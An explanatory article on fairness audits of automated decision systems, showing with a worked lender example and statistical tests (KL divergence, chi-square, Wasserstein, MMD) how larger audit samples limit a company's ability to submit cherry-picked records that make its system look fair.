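# Sample size as a defence against undetected data manipulation in fairness audits

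## What does a fairness audit measure, and who supplies the data?

A fairness audit is an outside check on whether an automated decision system treats groups of people alike. Banks, insurers and employers use such systems to decide who gets a loan, a policy or an interview, and an audit typically compares how often men and women, or members of different ethnic groups, get a favourable decision. The auditor rarely holds the records needed for that comparison and relies on a selection supplied by the company under audit. A company whose system treats groups unequally therefore has a motive and an opportunity to pick records that look fairer than the full data. The more records it must hand over, the less it can distort their make-up before a statistical comparison with the full data exposes the mismatch.

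### Who sees what

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, divide the work among three parties. The auditee is the company being audited, which holds the system and the full dataset. The auditor is an outside party who calculates a fairness measure and decides whether the system passes, knowing only what the auditee has disclosed. The supervisory authority, either a regulator (such as the ACPR for French banking) or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full data and check whether the audit was sound. If the authority chooses not to step in, the result rests on the disclosed records alone.

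Those records form the audit sample, and m is its size. The authority compares the sample with reference data, ideally the auditee's full dataset.

An authority that has the full data can calculate the fairness measure itself, without the sample. It still has a reason to study the sample, because Lafargue and colleagues make the auditee liable both for running an unfair system and for submitting records that do not let the auditor judge the system. To assess whether the records were adequate, the authority has to compare the sample with the full data.

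An auditee that publishes only a fairness score gives outsiders no way to tell whether the score is real, while one that publishes all its data gives away confidential information. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, an early treatment of the problem, describe a compromise in which the auditee releases a subset of records with the decision attached to each. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that companies still resist deeper access on grounds of trade secrets and privacy, and note that even querying a model can let outsiders reconstruct features of it or extract its training data. An honest company has these worries as much as a dishonest one, so a refusal to hand over the full dataset is weak evidence of dishonesty.

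### The ratio and the gap

Two measures of fairness matter most here, and both start from each group's rate of favourable decisions. The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

disparate impact ratio = lower rate ÷ higher rate

The ratio of the two groups' rates runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means equal rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the same two rates, so 0 means equality. Conventions vary a little. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) always puts the disadvantaged group's rate in the numerator, which allows a ratio above 1. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, keep the sign of the gap to show which group is favoured.

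The usual pass mark for the ratio is 0.8, from the American "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Enforcement agencies use it as a rule of thumb, not as the legal test of discrimination. One of those agencies, the EEOC, is close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The gap has no comparable pass mark, and Godinot and colleagues let the auditor choose the tolerance.

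The gap between two groups' favourable rates and the ratio of those rates can disagree. Rates of 90% and 75% give a gap of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 0.83, which passes. Rates of 30% and 15% give the same gap but a ratio of 0.5, which fails by a wide margin. At 2% and 1%, the ratio is still 0.5, but the gap is only one point. The ratio is therefore the stricter measure for systems that give few people a favourable decision.

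Neither the ratio nor the gap accounts for whether applicants in the two groups differ in ways that ought to matter. Other measures are meant to, such as the "equal opportunity difference", which compares only people for whom the favourable decision would have been correct. To use it, the auditor has to know what the correct decisions were, but nobody observes whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid the loan. The ratio and the gap require only each person's group and decision, which probably explains much of their popularity.

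### A lender with a ratio of 0.5

Suppose a lender has two equally sized groups of applicants. The lender's system approves 30% of group A and 15% of group B, so its disparate impact ratio is 0.5 and it fails the audit. But if the auditor receives 1,000 records, 500 from each group, with approval rates of 25% for group A and 20% for group B, the ratio is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 and the system passes.

| Records per 1,000 | Full data | Audit sample |
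|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 150 | 125 |
| Group A, refused | 350 | 375 |
| Group B, approved | 75 | 100 |
| Group B, refused | 425 | 400 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The system has not changed. Every record in the sample may be genuine and show the lender's real decision, yet future applicants in group B will still be half as likely to be approved as those in group A. Only the mix of records differs, and only slightly. Moving 50 of the 1,000 records from one row to another turns the first column into the second. Both columns also contain 500 records from each group and 225 approvals. An authority that compared only these totals would find nothing wrong, so it has to look at group and decision together.

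### Three reasons a sample can mislead

The sample in the table could have arisen without manipulation. Random samples differ somewhat from the data they are drawn from, and small samples tend to differ more. If the lender drew 50 records at random from each group, about one such sample in ten would score 0.8 or better. With 500 from each group, far fewer than one in a thousand would. This chance error can go in either direction, so it can also make a fair system look unfair. The American regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allows for it by letting agencies consider results over a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

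A tilted sample is one whose make-up the auditee has changed so that the system looks fairer than it is. A single tilted sample can look exactly like an honest one skewed by chance, and inspecting the 1,000 records alone won't tell them apart. The two differ in how often they occur. An honest sample of 1,000 from this lender's data would very rarely give a ratio of 0.8, but an auditee could produce that ratio every time by tilting the sample.

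In the third case, what the auditor observes differs from what the public gets, so it doesn't matter how the records were selected. The auditee may alter its answers during the audit. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The auditee may also change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, analyse a company that gets one model certified and then deploys another, which matches the first only on the cases the auditor inspected. In Volkswagen's similar emissions fraud, which Lafargue and colleagues mention as a precedent, cars recognised test conditions and ran cleaner only during the tests.

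These problems need different remedies. More records reduce chance error, whoever draws them. A tilted sample has to be compared with reference data, and the number of records determines how much that comparison can reveal. Altered answers and swapped models can escape both remedies, because the records may be a representative selection of cases with false decisions attached. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest the same division. Across many small simulated classifiers, more data and computing power did most to improve estimates of the demographic parity gap, while access to the model's internals did most to reveal whether a reported answer was the model's real one. What follows is mainly about the tilted sample.

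### What a test can get wrong

The authority checks whether an audit sample is tilted by running a representativeness test, a statistical test of whether the sample could be a random draw from the reference data. The null hypothesis, which the authority assumes until the evidence against it is strong enough, is that the auditee drew its records at random. The test does not measure fairness. An honest sample from the lender's data should pass the representativeness test but fail the 0.8 mark, while a tilted sample is meant to pass both.

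The test reduces the difference between the sample and the reference data to one number and flags the sample if that number exceeds a threshold. Honest samples also differ from the reference data, so any useful threshold will sometimes flag one. The probability of this is called the false alarm rate. Lafargue and colleagues run their tests at a 95% confidence level, which means a false alarm rate of 5%, so a single test will flag on average one in twenty auditees that draw their records honestly. A flag is therefore a reason to demand more data or an explanation, but not proof of fraud.

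Power is the probability that the test flags a sample tilted by a stated amount. The same test has more power against a tilt from 0.5 to 0.8 than against one from 0.5 to 0.6. If its power against the larger tilt is 80%, it flags four in five samples tilted that far. The authority can raise the threshold to flag fewer honest auditees, but for a fixed number of records this lowers the power, because more tilted samples also pass. A pass means little until somebody states the power, since a weak test on a handful of records will pass nearly everyone.

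### Two ways to measure the distance

The "one number" in such a test is often a distance between two distributions, where a distribution lists the share of the data in each category. Two distances are common in this field, and they are sensitive to different kinds of differences between the distributions.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the shares row by row. Write p for a row's share of the audit sample and q for its share of the reference data. Then

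KL divergence = sum over all rows of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the lender, the first row gives 0.125 × ln(0.125 ÷ 0.150), or −0.02279. The other three give 0.02587, 0.02877 and −0.02425, and the total is about 0.0076. Identical columns would give 0.

*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (2014) explains the formula in terms of likelihood, which makes that small figure easier to interpret. Approved applicants from group B make up 10% of the tilted sample and 7.5% of the full data, so each such record is 1.33 times as likely under the tilted mix as under the honest one. For a refused applicant from group B, the factor is 0.94, so that record is slightly more likely under the honest mix. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these factors over the tilted sample. An average of 0.0076 corresponds to a factor of about 1.008, so a typical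 record is less than one per cent more likely under the tilted mix. A single record is therefore very weak evidence, but the factors multiply as records accumulate, so the KL divergence determines how many records a test needs.

The measure is not symmetric: if the columns are swapped, the lender's figure is 0.0074. It is also infinite whenever the sample contains a kind of record that never appears in the reference data. This makes sense because even one such record proves that the sample did not come from that data.

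The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where the work of each move is the share of records moved times the distance it travels. Fukuchi and colleagues define it this way for a finite set of records. Lafargue and colleagues use a version that squares each distance, which gives long moves more weight. In the lender's table, suppose a change of decision or a change of group each counts as a distance of 1. The plan that takes the least work moves 2.5% of the records out of "group A, approved" and another 2.5% out of "group B, refused", each by one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05.

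The Wasserstein distance adds little when there are only four boxes, but it is more useful for quantities such as income. Take a reference dataset of four applicants who earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 euros, and compare it with a list in which the last figure is 51,000. A quarter of the data has moved by 1,000 euros, so the Wasserstein distance is 250. If the last figure were 90,000, the distance would be 10,000. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, because neither 51,000 nor 90,000 occurs in the reference data, so it does not distinguish the small change from the large one. The Wasserstein distance does, but unlike the KL divergence, it requires somebody to decide how many euros of income count for as much as a year of age, or as a change from refused to approved.

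## How can an authority tell whether a sample is representative?

An authority can't tell much from a distance of 0.0076 or 0.05 between an audit sample and the full data until it knows how far unmanipulated samples of the same size usually are from the full data. If it holds the full data, it can find out by drawing such samples itself.

### Comparing the sample with honest ones

The resampling test has four steps:

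1. Draw m records at random from the reference data, as an honest auditee would, and measure how far this honest sample lies from the reference data.
2. Repeat the draw many times, say 1,000, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th percentile as the limit. With 1,000 draws, this is the 950th distance.
4. Measure the audit sample's distance in the same way, and flag the sample if it lies beyond the limit.

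The limit is set so that 5% of honest samples exceed it, which is the false alarm rate. The method works with any distance and needs no theory about how the distance behaves. But the simulated draws have to match what an honest auditee would do. An honest auditee wouldn't send the same record twice, so the authority should draw records without replacement. The simulated samples also have to be the same size as the audit sample. In the lender's case, an authority that judged samples of 200 records by the KL limit for 1,000 would flag about two honest samples in three.

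The limit depends on sample size because chance errors are smaller in larger samples. Approved applicants from group B make up 7.5% of the lender's full data. In random samples of m records, their share varies around 7.5% with a standard deviation of √(0.075 × 0.925 ÷ m).

| Records (m) | Standard deviation of the 7.5% share | Approximate KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 points | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 0.0039 |
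| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.00039 |

In the tilted sample the share is 10%, which is 2.5 points too high. An error of that size is ordinary chance in a sample of 100 records, but it is three standard deviations in a sample of 1,000. The tilted sample's KL divergence of 0.0076 is likewise well inside the limit for 100 records and well outside the limit for 1,000. Increasing the number of records tenfold divides the standard deviation by about three and the KL limit by ten, because the KL divergence grows with the square of small differences.

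### A test on the lender's four boxes

For a table as small as the lender's, the authority can skip the simulation and use Pearson's chi-square test, which Penn State's *Lesson 16*, part of an online statistics course, introduces with the question of whether a sample of students is representative of the university. The test compares the count in each box with the count that the reference data would lead one to expect:

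chi-square = sum over all boxes of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

| Box | Observed | Expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 125 | 150 | 4.17 |
| Group A, refused | 375 | 350 | 1.79 |
| Group B, approved | 100 | 75 | 8.33 |
| Group B, refused | 400 | 425 | 1.47 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.76 |

Every box is off by 25 records, but 25 extra records matter most where only 75 are expected. The limit depends on the number of "degrees of freedom", which is one less than the number of boxes. Four boxes give three degrees of freedom, because three counts and the total determine the fourth. With a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is then 7.815. The tilted sample scores twice that, and only about one honestly drawn sample in 800 would score so high.

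With 200 records in the same proportions, the total would be 3.15 and the sample would pass, although its disparate impact ratio would still be 0.8.

When the differences are small, the chi-square total is roughly 2 × m × the KL divergence. For the lender, this is 2 × 1,000 × 0.0076, or 15.2. The KL limits in the earlier table come from the same approximation, with each limit equal to 7.815 ÷ (2m).

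The standard limit is reliable only if every expected count is at least 5, according to Statistics LibreTexts' *Testing for goodness of fit using chi-square*. For the lender, that requires a sample of at least 67 records, or 1,000 if its system approved only 1% of group B. The standard limit also assumes that the sample is a small part of the full data. If the auditee hands over a fifth of its records, honest samples vary less and the correct limit falls to about 6.3. Resampling without putting records back accounts for this automatically.

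### What each distance responds to

The lender's table has only two variables, whereas real records also contain income, age, occupation and so on. Researchers have proposed several distance measures for comparing such data, and a skew that is obvious under one may be hard to detect under another.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one variable at a time. For income, it compares the share of people earning each amount or less in the sample with the same share in the reference data, and takes the largest gap. In the earlier example of four applicants, the gap is 0.25 whether the top income rises to 51,000 or to 90,000, so the test does not measure how far that income moved. OpenTURNS's *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov goodness of fit test for continuous data*, the manual page of a statistics library, restricts the test to a single continuous variable. StatsRef's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* also allows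 ordered categories, but recommends continuous data. The test is poorly suited to yes-or-no decisions, because it can only detect a difference in the overall approval rate. The lender's full data and its tilted sample both have an approval rate of 22.5%, so a KS test on the decisions would give a gap of exactly zero.

The KL divergence detects any change in the shares of the boxes, but it works poorly when the boxes are very fine. If each of the n records in the reference data is unique, any sample of m different records from those data has a KL divergence of ln(n ÷ m), whether or not the auditee chose them honestly, so the test cannot detect a dishonest selection. It does detect a record that the auditee has altered into one that the reference data lack, because the divergence becomes infinite. In the experiments by Lafargue and colleagues, the KL tests rejected every sample with altered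 records on three of seven datasets.

The authority can sort incomes into bands to make the KL or chi-square test useful for income. NIST, the American standards institute, advises using bands that each hold an equal share of the data, because they generally give the test the most power. It quotes two rules of thumb, one suggesting about 32 bands for 1,000 records and the other requiring at least five records in each band. The second rule soon becomes impossible to meet with several features. Five features with four bands each, combined with two groups and two decisions, make 4,096 boxes, which would need more than 20,000 records to average five each.

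The Wasserstein distance needs no bands and accounts for how far values have moved. But it adds all movements together, so chance differences in age, income and every other feature between honest samples and the full data raise the limit. This makes a tilt that mostly affects decisions harder to detect. If the authority's scales give income a lot of weight and the decision little, a shift in decisions barely changes the total.

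The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity score for each pair of records, called a kernel, which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, give a formula that amounts to this:

MMD² = average similarity within the sample + average similarity within the reference data − 2 × average similarity between the two

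If both sets have the same make-up, records resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the terms cancel. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough records the test can detect any difference. With fewer records, the differences it detects depend largely on the kernel. For the lender, suppose two records score 1 if they are in the same box, 0.5 if they differ in group or decision, and 0.25 if they differ in both. MMD² is then 0.000625. If the last two scores are 0.9 and 0.81 instead, MMD² is 25 times smaller. The limit also falls, but by much less, so the same tilt is harder to detect.

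### Group and decision, or every feature?

The disparate impact ratio depends only on the four counts of people by group and decision, so nobody can change it without changing at least some of the corresponding shares. A test on group and decision alone checks for these changes and ignores chance variation in everything else. It is therefore the natural first test for an authority that only wants to know whether the reported ratio is trustworthy.

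A test that only counts applicants by group and decision can't show whether the applicants within each count are representative. A sample could have the right number of refused applicants from group B but include only the poorest of them, which would make the refusals look better justified than they are. This would mislead an auditor who compares applicants with similar incomes, and only a test that includes income can reveal the problem. A test on the features alone can't detect manipulation if the auditee changed only the recorded groups or decisions.

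### Seven tests at once

In a study first released in July 2025 and since revised, Lafargue and colleagues combine both approaches in seven tests. They apply the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the MMD once to group and decision alone, and once to group and decision together with all the other features. The seventh test is a KS test on the decisions. For their main measure, the highest undetected ratio, a tilted sample counts as undetected only if it passes all seven.

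The tests overlap a good deal in what they detect. When Lafargue and colleagues left out the two MMD tests, detection hardly changed, except on a bank-fraud dataset, where the highest undetected ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.85 for samples of a fifth of the data. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) gives some theoretical reason to expect this overlap, because it links the Wasserstein distance to the MMD through a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. The tests also differ greatly in running time. With 4,000 records, the KL test on group and decision took an average of 0.02 seconds, and the Wasserstein test on all features took 32 seconds.

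Using seven tests raises the risk of accusing an honest auditee. If each has a false alarm rate of 5% and the tests are independent, about 30% of honest samples fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁷). Because the tests examine the same records, their false alarms probably coincide to some extent, which would lower the joint rate. It must lie between 5%, if the same honest samples fail every test, and 35%, if no honest sample fails more than one. Lafargue and colleagues report results for tilted samples but no joint false alarm rate, so their detection results may partly reflect a set of tests that together reject more than 5% of honest samples.

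The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the seven tests then runs at about 0.7%, with its limit at roughly the 99.3rd percentile of the honest distances, and the joint rate cannot exceed 5%. The correction also lowers each test's power. For the lender's four boxes, the chi-square limit rises from 7.8 to about 12.1. The tilted sample of 1,000 records scores 15.8 and still fails. A sample of 600 records in the same proportions would score 9.5, so it would be flagged if this were the only test but not if it were one of seven.

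Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. Resampling offers a more exact correction:

1. Run all seven tests on each simulated honest sample.
2. Express each distance as a percentile among the honest samples, and note the sample's most extreme percentile.
3. Set the limit so that only 5% of honest samples have a more extreme one.

This accounts for the overlap, however large it is, and keeps the joint false alarm rate at 5%. It needs far more than 1,000 draws, because with only 1,000, a limit near the 99th percentile would depend on about ten samples. An authority can also run fewer tests. Without the two MMD tests, a Bonferroni correction would allow a rate of 1% for each of the other five. The authority should choose its tests before it sees the sample, since adding tests until one fails would raise the false alarm rate again.

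### Why more features can make a test weaker

Adding features may make an MMD test less able to detect a difference between samples. The error in estimating the MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the sample size, however many features there are. This was used to argue that extra features do no harm, but Reddi and colleagues point out that a small estimation error doesn't guarantee a powerful test. The true MMD may also shrink as features are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero.

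Whether power falls also depends on what the added features contain. Some earlier experiments shifted every feature a little, so each new feature added evidence and power fell only slowly. Reddi and colleagues instead kept the total evidence the same by holding the KL divergence constant. In one experiment, they compared two bell-shaped distributions whose averages differed by 1 in a single feature, then added features in which the distributions were identical. Power fell steadily for every kernel setting they tried. A tilted sample that differs from the full data mainly in group and decision resembles this experiment, since postcode and occupation add noise but little evidence.

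Consistent with this, Yan and Zhang (2022) show theoretically in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* that the kinds of difference such tests can detect depend jointly on the number of features and the number of records. In preliminary fairness-auditing experiments, Fukuchi and colleagues also found that tests on several features at once had very little power. For a simulated lender, they therefore assumed that the authority already knew income was the only feature behind the decisions, and had it run a KS test on income alone.

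Images are an extreme case, because a photograph contains many thousands of pixel values and the distance between two sets of pixels has little to do with what the pictures show. Two portraits of the same person in different light can be further apart than portraits of two strangers. The usual solution is to pass each image through a neural network trained to recognise objects or faces and compare the learned features, the much shorter list of numbers that the network produces just before its final answer. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes a test that averages the learned features in each set of images and measures the distance between the averages. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared a broad range of methods for detecting changes in data and got the best results from tests on the output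 of pre-trained classifiers.

Lafargue and colleagues tried three networks on a collection of celebrity portraits and found the smallest, ResNet18, the easiest to fool. They recommend testing both the pixels and the features from a strong network, and they suggest that the authority avoid a network the auditee is likely to have used. These measures may offer only limited protection, since with samples of a tenth of the data, tests on learned features still missed tilted samples with ratios of 0.95 or more in 14 of the 18 combinations they tried.

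### When the authority has only outside data

Sometimes the authority cannot get the auditee's full data and has to use a census, a survey or public records. These describe the population but not the auditee's decisions, so the authority cannot fill in the four boxes. It can only check whether the people in the sample resemble those in the reference data. A test that compares only group sizes would miss the lender's tilt, which leaves them unchanged.

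Other features may still reveal the tilt. If the lender approves mainly high earners, adding approved applicants from group B and removing refused ones will tend to raise that group's average income. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore tested income within each group as well as overall. Their simulated authority had 200 reference records without decisions and received a sample of 200. In the setting most favourable to the auditee, all three tests flagged tilted samples about 5% of the time, no more often than they would flag honest ones.

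A small reference dataset also limits how much a larger audit sample can help, because the reference data have chance errors of their own. For simple comparisons of averages or shares, comparing m audit records with n reference records is only as informative as comparing m × n ÷ (m + n) audit records with the full population. With an audit sample of 1,000 and a reference set of 1,000, that is 500 records. Demanding 10,000 records from the auditee raises this to 909, and no number of audit records can raise it above 1,000.

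The resampling test has to change too, because the authority no longer has the full data to draw from. It can instead use a permutation test, following the steps in Reddi and colleagues. The authority pools the two sets of records, shuffles them, splits them into sets of the original sizes and measures the distance between the new sets. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance tends to be when the split is random, and the 95th percentile of these distances again serves as the limit.

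The chi-square test still works if the reference is a set of population percentages known almost exactly. Statistics LibreTexts compares the ethnic make-up of 275 jurors with that of registered voters in the same area. The chi-square total is 5.89, below the limit of 7.815, so the difference could be due to chance. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) compares the ages and skin types in collections of face images with worldwide figures. A neural network labels the ages and skin types and makes some mistakes, so the paper adapts the tests to allow for the network's error rate. Otherwise a large sample could fail because of labelling errors alone.

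A flag is harder to interpret in these cases because a lender's applicants need not mirror the population, whereas jurors are supposed to mirror the voters. A bank that specialises in student loans, for example, will have younger applicants than the census population. The more of the bank's records the authority tests, the more likely it is to flag an honest sample.

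## Why do more records leave less room for manipulation?

An authority that holds the full data can make its comparison stricter by demanding a larger audit sample. Lafargue and colleagues call sample size "the most effective lever" for limiting manipulation. To reach the pass mark, a manipulated sample must differ from the full data by some minimum amount, and each additional record adds evidence of that difference.

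### The least an auditee has to change

Many different mixes of the lender's records have a ratio of 0.8. For example, approval rates of 25% and 20% produce it, and so do rates of 30% and 24%. Some mixes are closer to the full data than others, and Lafargue and colleagues treat the auditee's task as a search for the closest. That mix is the worst case for the authority because its KL divergence from the full data, D, is the least evidence per record that the authority can expect from any mix that meets the pass mark.

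For the lender, D is about 0.0076 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The tilted sample in the running example has the same D, because it happens to be about as close to the full data as a mix with a ratio of 0.8 can be. Rates of 30% and 24% would give a D of 0.0139, nearly twice as much.

The authority can design its test against the closest mix that meets the pass mark without knowing which mix the auditee chose, because every other mix that meets the mark gives that test at least as much evidence on average. This follows from a theorem that Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, compare to Pythagoras's, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The theorem requires that a blend of any two mixes that meet the mark also meets it. That is true here as long as the sample keeps the two groups in their original proportions. If the sample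 changed those proportions, the authority could notice that too.

### How the evidence adds up

The factor of about 1.008 per record in favour of the tilted mix grows to exp(m × D) over m records. For 100 records in the tilted proportions, the combined factor is just over 2, which is almost no evidence. For 1,000 records, it is about 2,000. Cover and Thomas prove that if the records are random draws from the tilted mix, the logarithm of the combined factor, divided by m, approaches D as m grows. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on m × D, so an authority can make up for a small D with a large m.

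A result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test for telling two known mixes apart. For any given false alarm rate, the test with the highest power is the one that flags a sample when the combined factor exceeds a limit. Its power is easy to approximate for small tilts. The logarithm of the factor averages about +mD in tilted samples and −mD in honest ones, and in both cases its standard deviation is about √(2mD). The two averages are therefore √(2mD) standard deviations apart. With a 5% false alarm rate, the limit lies 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average, so

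power ≈ Φ(√(2mD) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Records (m) | Separation in standard deviations | Power of the best test | Power of the chi-square test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 34% | 16% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 79% | 54% |
| 700 | 3.3 | 95% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 99% | 93% |

The third column is an upper limit on how well any test of group and decision could detect this tilt at a 5% false alarm rate. The chi-square test on the lender's four boxes does worse because it tests for every kind of mismatch, including those that would make the lender look less fair. Both columns assume that the auditee draws its records at random from the tilted mix.

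The Chernoff–Stein lemma shows that if the authority holds the false alarm rate fixed as the sample grows, the best test's chance of missing the tilt falls roughly as exp(−mD). Strictly, the D in this lemma is the divergence with the two columns swapped, which is 0.0074 for the lender, but the difference hardly matters for small tilts. The exponential rate does not depend on the false alarm rate. An authority that tolerates 20% false alarms is less likely to miss the tilt than one that tolerates 1% with the same number of records, but in the long run each extra record reduces both authorities' chance of a miss by the same factor.

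MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I*, a set of lecture notes, turns the lemma into a rule of thumb:

records needed ≈ ln(1 ÷ acceptable chance of a miss) ÷ D

For a 5% chance of missing the lender's tilt, the rule gives 394 records, but the power formula gives about 710. The rule's figure is too low because it leaves out the records needed to keep false alarms to 5%. The rule becomes accurate only when the acceptable chance of a miss is extremely small. The notes apply it to a chance of 10⁻⁴⁰, far below anything an auditor would ask for. The lemma is therefore a good guide to how quickly the risk falls, but an authority that used it to set a sample size would require too few records.

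### Four times the records, half the tilt

The lender's tilted sample moves 50 of every 1,000 records from one box to another. If it moved only 25, the approval rates would be 27.5% and 17.5%, the ratio would be 0.64, and the KL divergence would be 0.0019, a quarter of the original 0.0076. Halving the tilt divides the evidence per record by four, so the authority needs four times as many records to have the same chance of detecting it.

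| Records (m) | Records moved per 1,000 | Ratio in the tilted mix | Excess over the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 6,400 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

In each row, the best test catches about four in five tilted samples. The largest tilt with a given chance of being missed shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as chance errors do. This is because a tilt goes undetected when it is about as small as the chance differences between unmanipulated samples.

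The square relationship is exact only for very small tilts, but a lower bound holds for tilts of any size. An inequality in Cover and Thomas implies that if a tilt moves a share t of the records, the KL divergence D is at least 2t². For the lender, t is 0.05, so D is at least 0.005, whatever the approval rates. An auditee who makes a large tilt can't get D below this bound by choosing which boxes to change.

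Additional records help less as the sample grows. The first 400 records make it risky to claim a ratio of 0.8, but going from 1,600 to 6,400 only lowers the comparable ratio from 0.64 to 0.57. An authority that cares mainly about the 0.8 mark gains little from the later records. Very small samples, by contrast, leave room for almost any manipulation. With fewer than about 180 records, even the best test would miss more than one in five samples drawn from a mix in which the two groups had exactly equal approval rates.

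### Why some systems need far more records

D depends on the system under audit, so no single number of records suits every audit. The table below changes one feature of the lender at a time. D is again the divergence of the closest mix with a ratio of 0.8, and the last column comes from the power formula.

| Lender | D | Records for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, approval rates of 30% and 15% | 0.0076 | 700 |
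| Same rates, but group B is 10% of applicants | 0.0025 | 2,100 |
| Equal groups, rates of 3% and 1.5% | 0.0006 | 9,000 |
| Equal groups, rates of 30% and 21% | 0.0007 | 7,300 |

When group B is small, changing a few records has a large effect on its approval rate, so fewer than 20 records in 1,000 have to move, compared with 50 when the groups are equal. A sample of 2,100 contains about 210 records from group B, which is not far from the 350 in the original lender's sample of 700. The total has to rise mainly because most of the records come from outside group B.

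Rare approvals cause a similar problem. If two groups have approval rates of 3% and 1.5%, approved applicants make up little more than 2% of the data, and most of the evidence lies in those few records. An authority auditing a selective employer may therefore need more than ten times as many records as one auditing a lender that approves more applicants but has the same ratio between the groups' approval rates.

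In the last row the true ratio is 0.7, so the auditee needs a smaller tilt to present it as 0.8. A smaller tilt is harder to detect, but it also misleads less than presenting a ratio of 0.5 as 0.8. The authority may reasonably decide that catching it isn't worth 7,300 records.

Lafargue and colleagues calculated the divergence needed to reach a ratio of 0.8 on seven benchmark datasets, and the results vary just as widely. On four of them, the smallest value they found for group and decision was between 0.02 and 0.06, which requires roughly 90 to 270 records for 95% power. On the other three, the value rounds to 0.00, which means it is below 0.005 and requires more than 1,000 records. Two of those three datasets started with ratios of 0.67 and 0.69, close to the pass mark. The third, on bank fraud, started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its cases were positive, so it resembles the lender that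 approves very few people.

### The number of records matters more than the fraction

The formula m × D does not include the size of the full dataset. A sample of 700 records gives almost the same power to detect the tilt whether the lender has 100,000 applicants or 10 million, because the tilt changes the proportions in the sample, and the chance errors in those proportions depend on the sample size, m.

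Requiring a fixed percentage of records gives very uneven protection. Ten per cent of 1,000 applicants is 100 records, and the best test would catch only about a third of samples tilted to 0.8. Ten per cent of a million applicants is 100,000 records, more than a hundred times the number needed for this tilt. Percentages in published results need the same caution. Lafargue and colleagues report sample sizes as 10% or 20% of each dataset, but one of their datasets had 5,000 records and the other six had 20,000, so "10%" means 500 records in one case and 2,000 in the others.

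The fraction does matter when it is large, because honest samples then vary less. Statisticians allow for this with the finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance of honest samples by about 1 − m/n, where n is the size of the full dataset. If a very large dataset would require m₀ records, a smaller one requires about

m = m₀ ÷ (1 + m₀ ÷ n)

| Records in the full dataset (n) | Records needed in place of 700 |
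|---|---|
| 1,000 | 412 |
| 10,000 | 654 |
| 100,000 | 695 |

When the sample is under a twentieth of the data, the correction makes a difference of less than 5% and the authority can ignore it. With a dataset of 1,000 records, it reduces the sample by nearly 300 records, although the sample is still 41% of the data. If the auditee has to hand over everything, there is no chance error, and a single missing or altered record proves that the submission is incomplete or false.

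### When the auditee can choose among many samples

The power figures apply to an auditee that draws one sample from the tilted mix and submits it regardless of how it looks. An auditee that can look at many candidate samples and submit the most flattering one has better odds of avoiding detection, even if it draws every candidate honestly from the full data.

Sanov's theorem shows how quickly unrepresentative mixes become less likely as an honest sample grows. For any set of such mixes, the chance that a random sample of m records lands in the set falls roughly as exp(−mD), where D is the KL divergence of the closest mix in the set from the true distribution. Cover and Thomas use the example of a fair coin that lands heads at least 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The closest mix in that set is 70% heads, and the chance is about 1 in 2¹¹⁹.

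For the lender, the set contains every mix with a ratio of at least 0.8, and D is again 0.0076. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove that exp(−mD) is an upper limit at every sample size when the set is defined by a limit on an average, as the pass mark effectively is when the group sizes are fixed. The chance that an honest sample of 1,000 records reaches 0.8 is therefore at most about one in 2,000. This limit is cautious, and the true chance is nearer one in 20,000. An auditee could draw 20,000 samples by computer in seconds.

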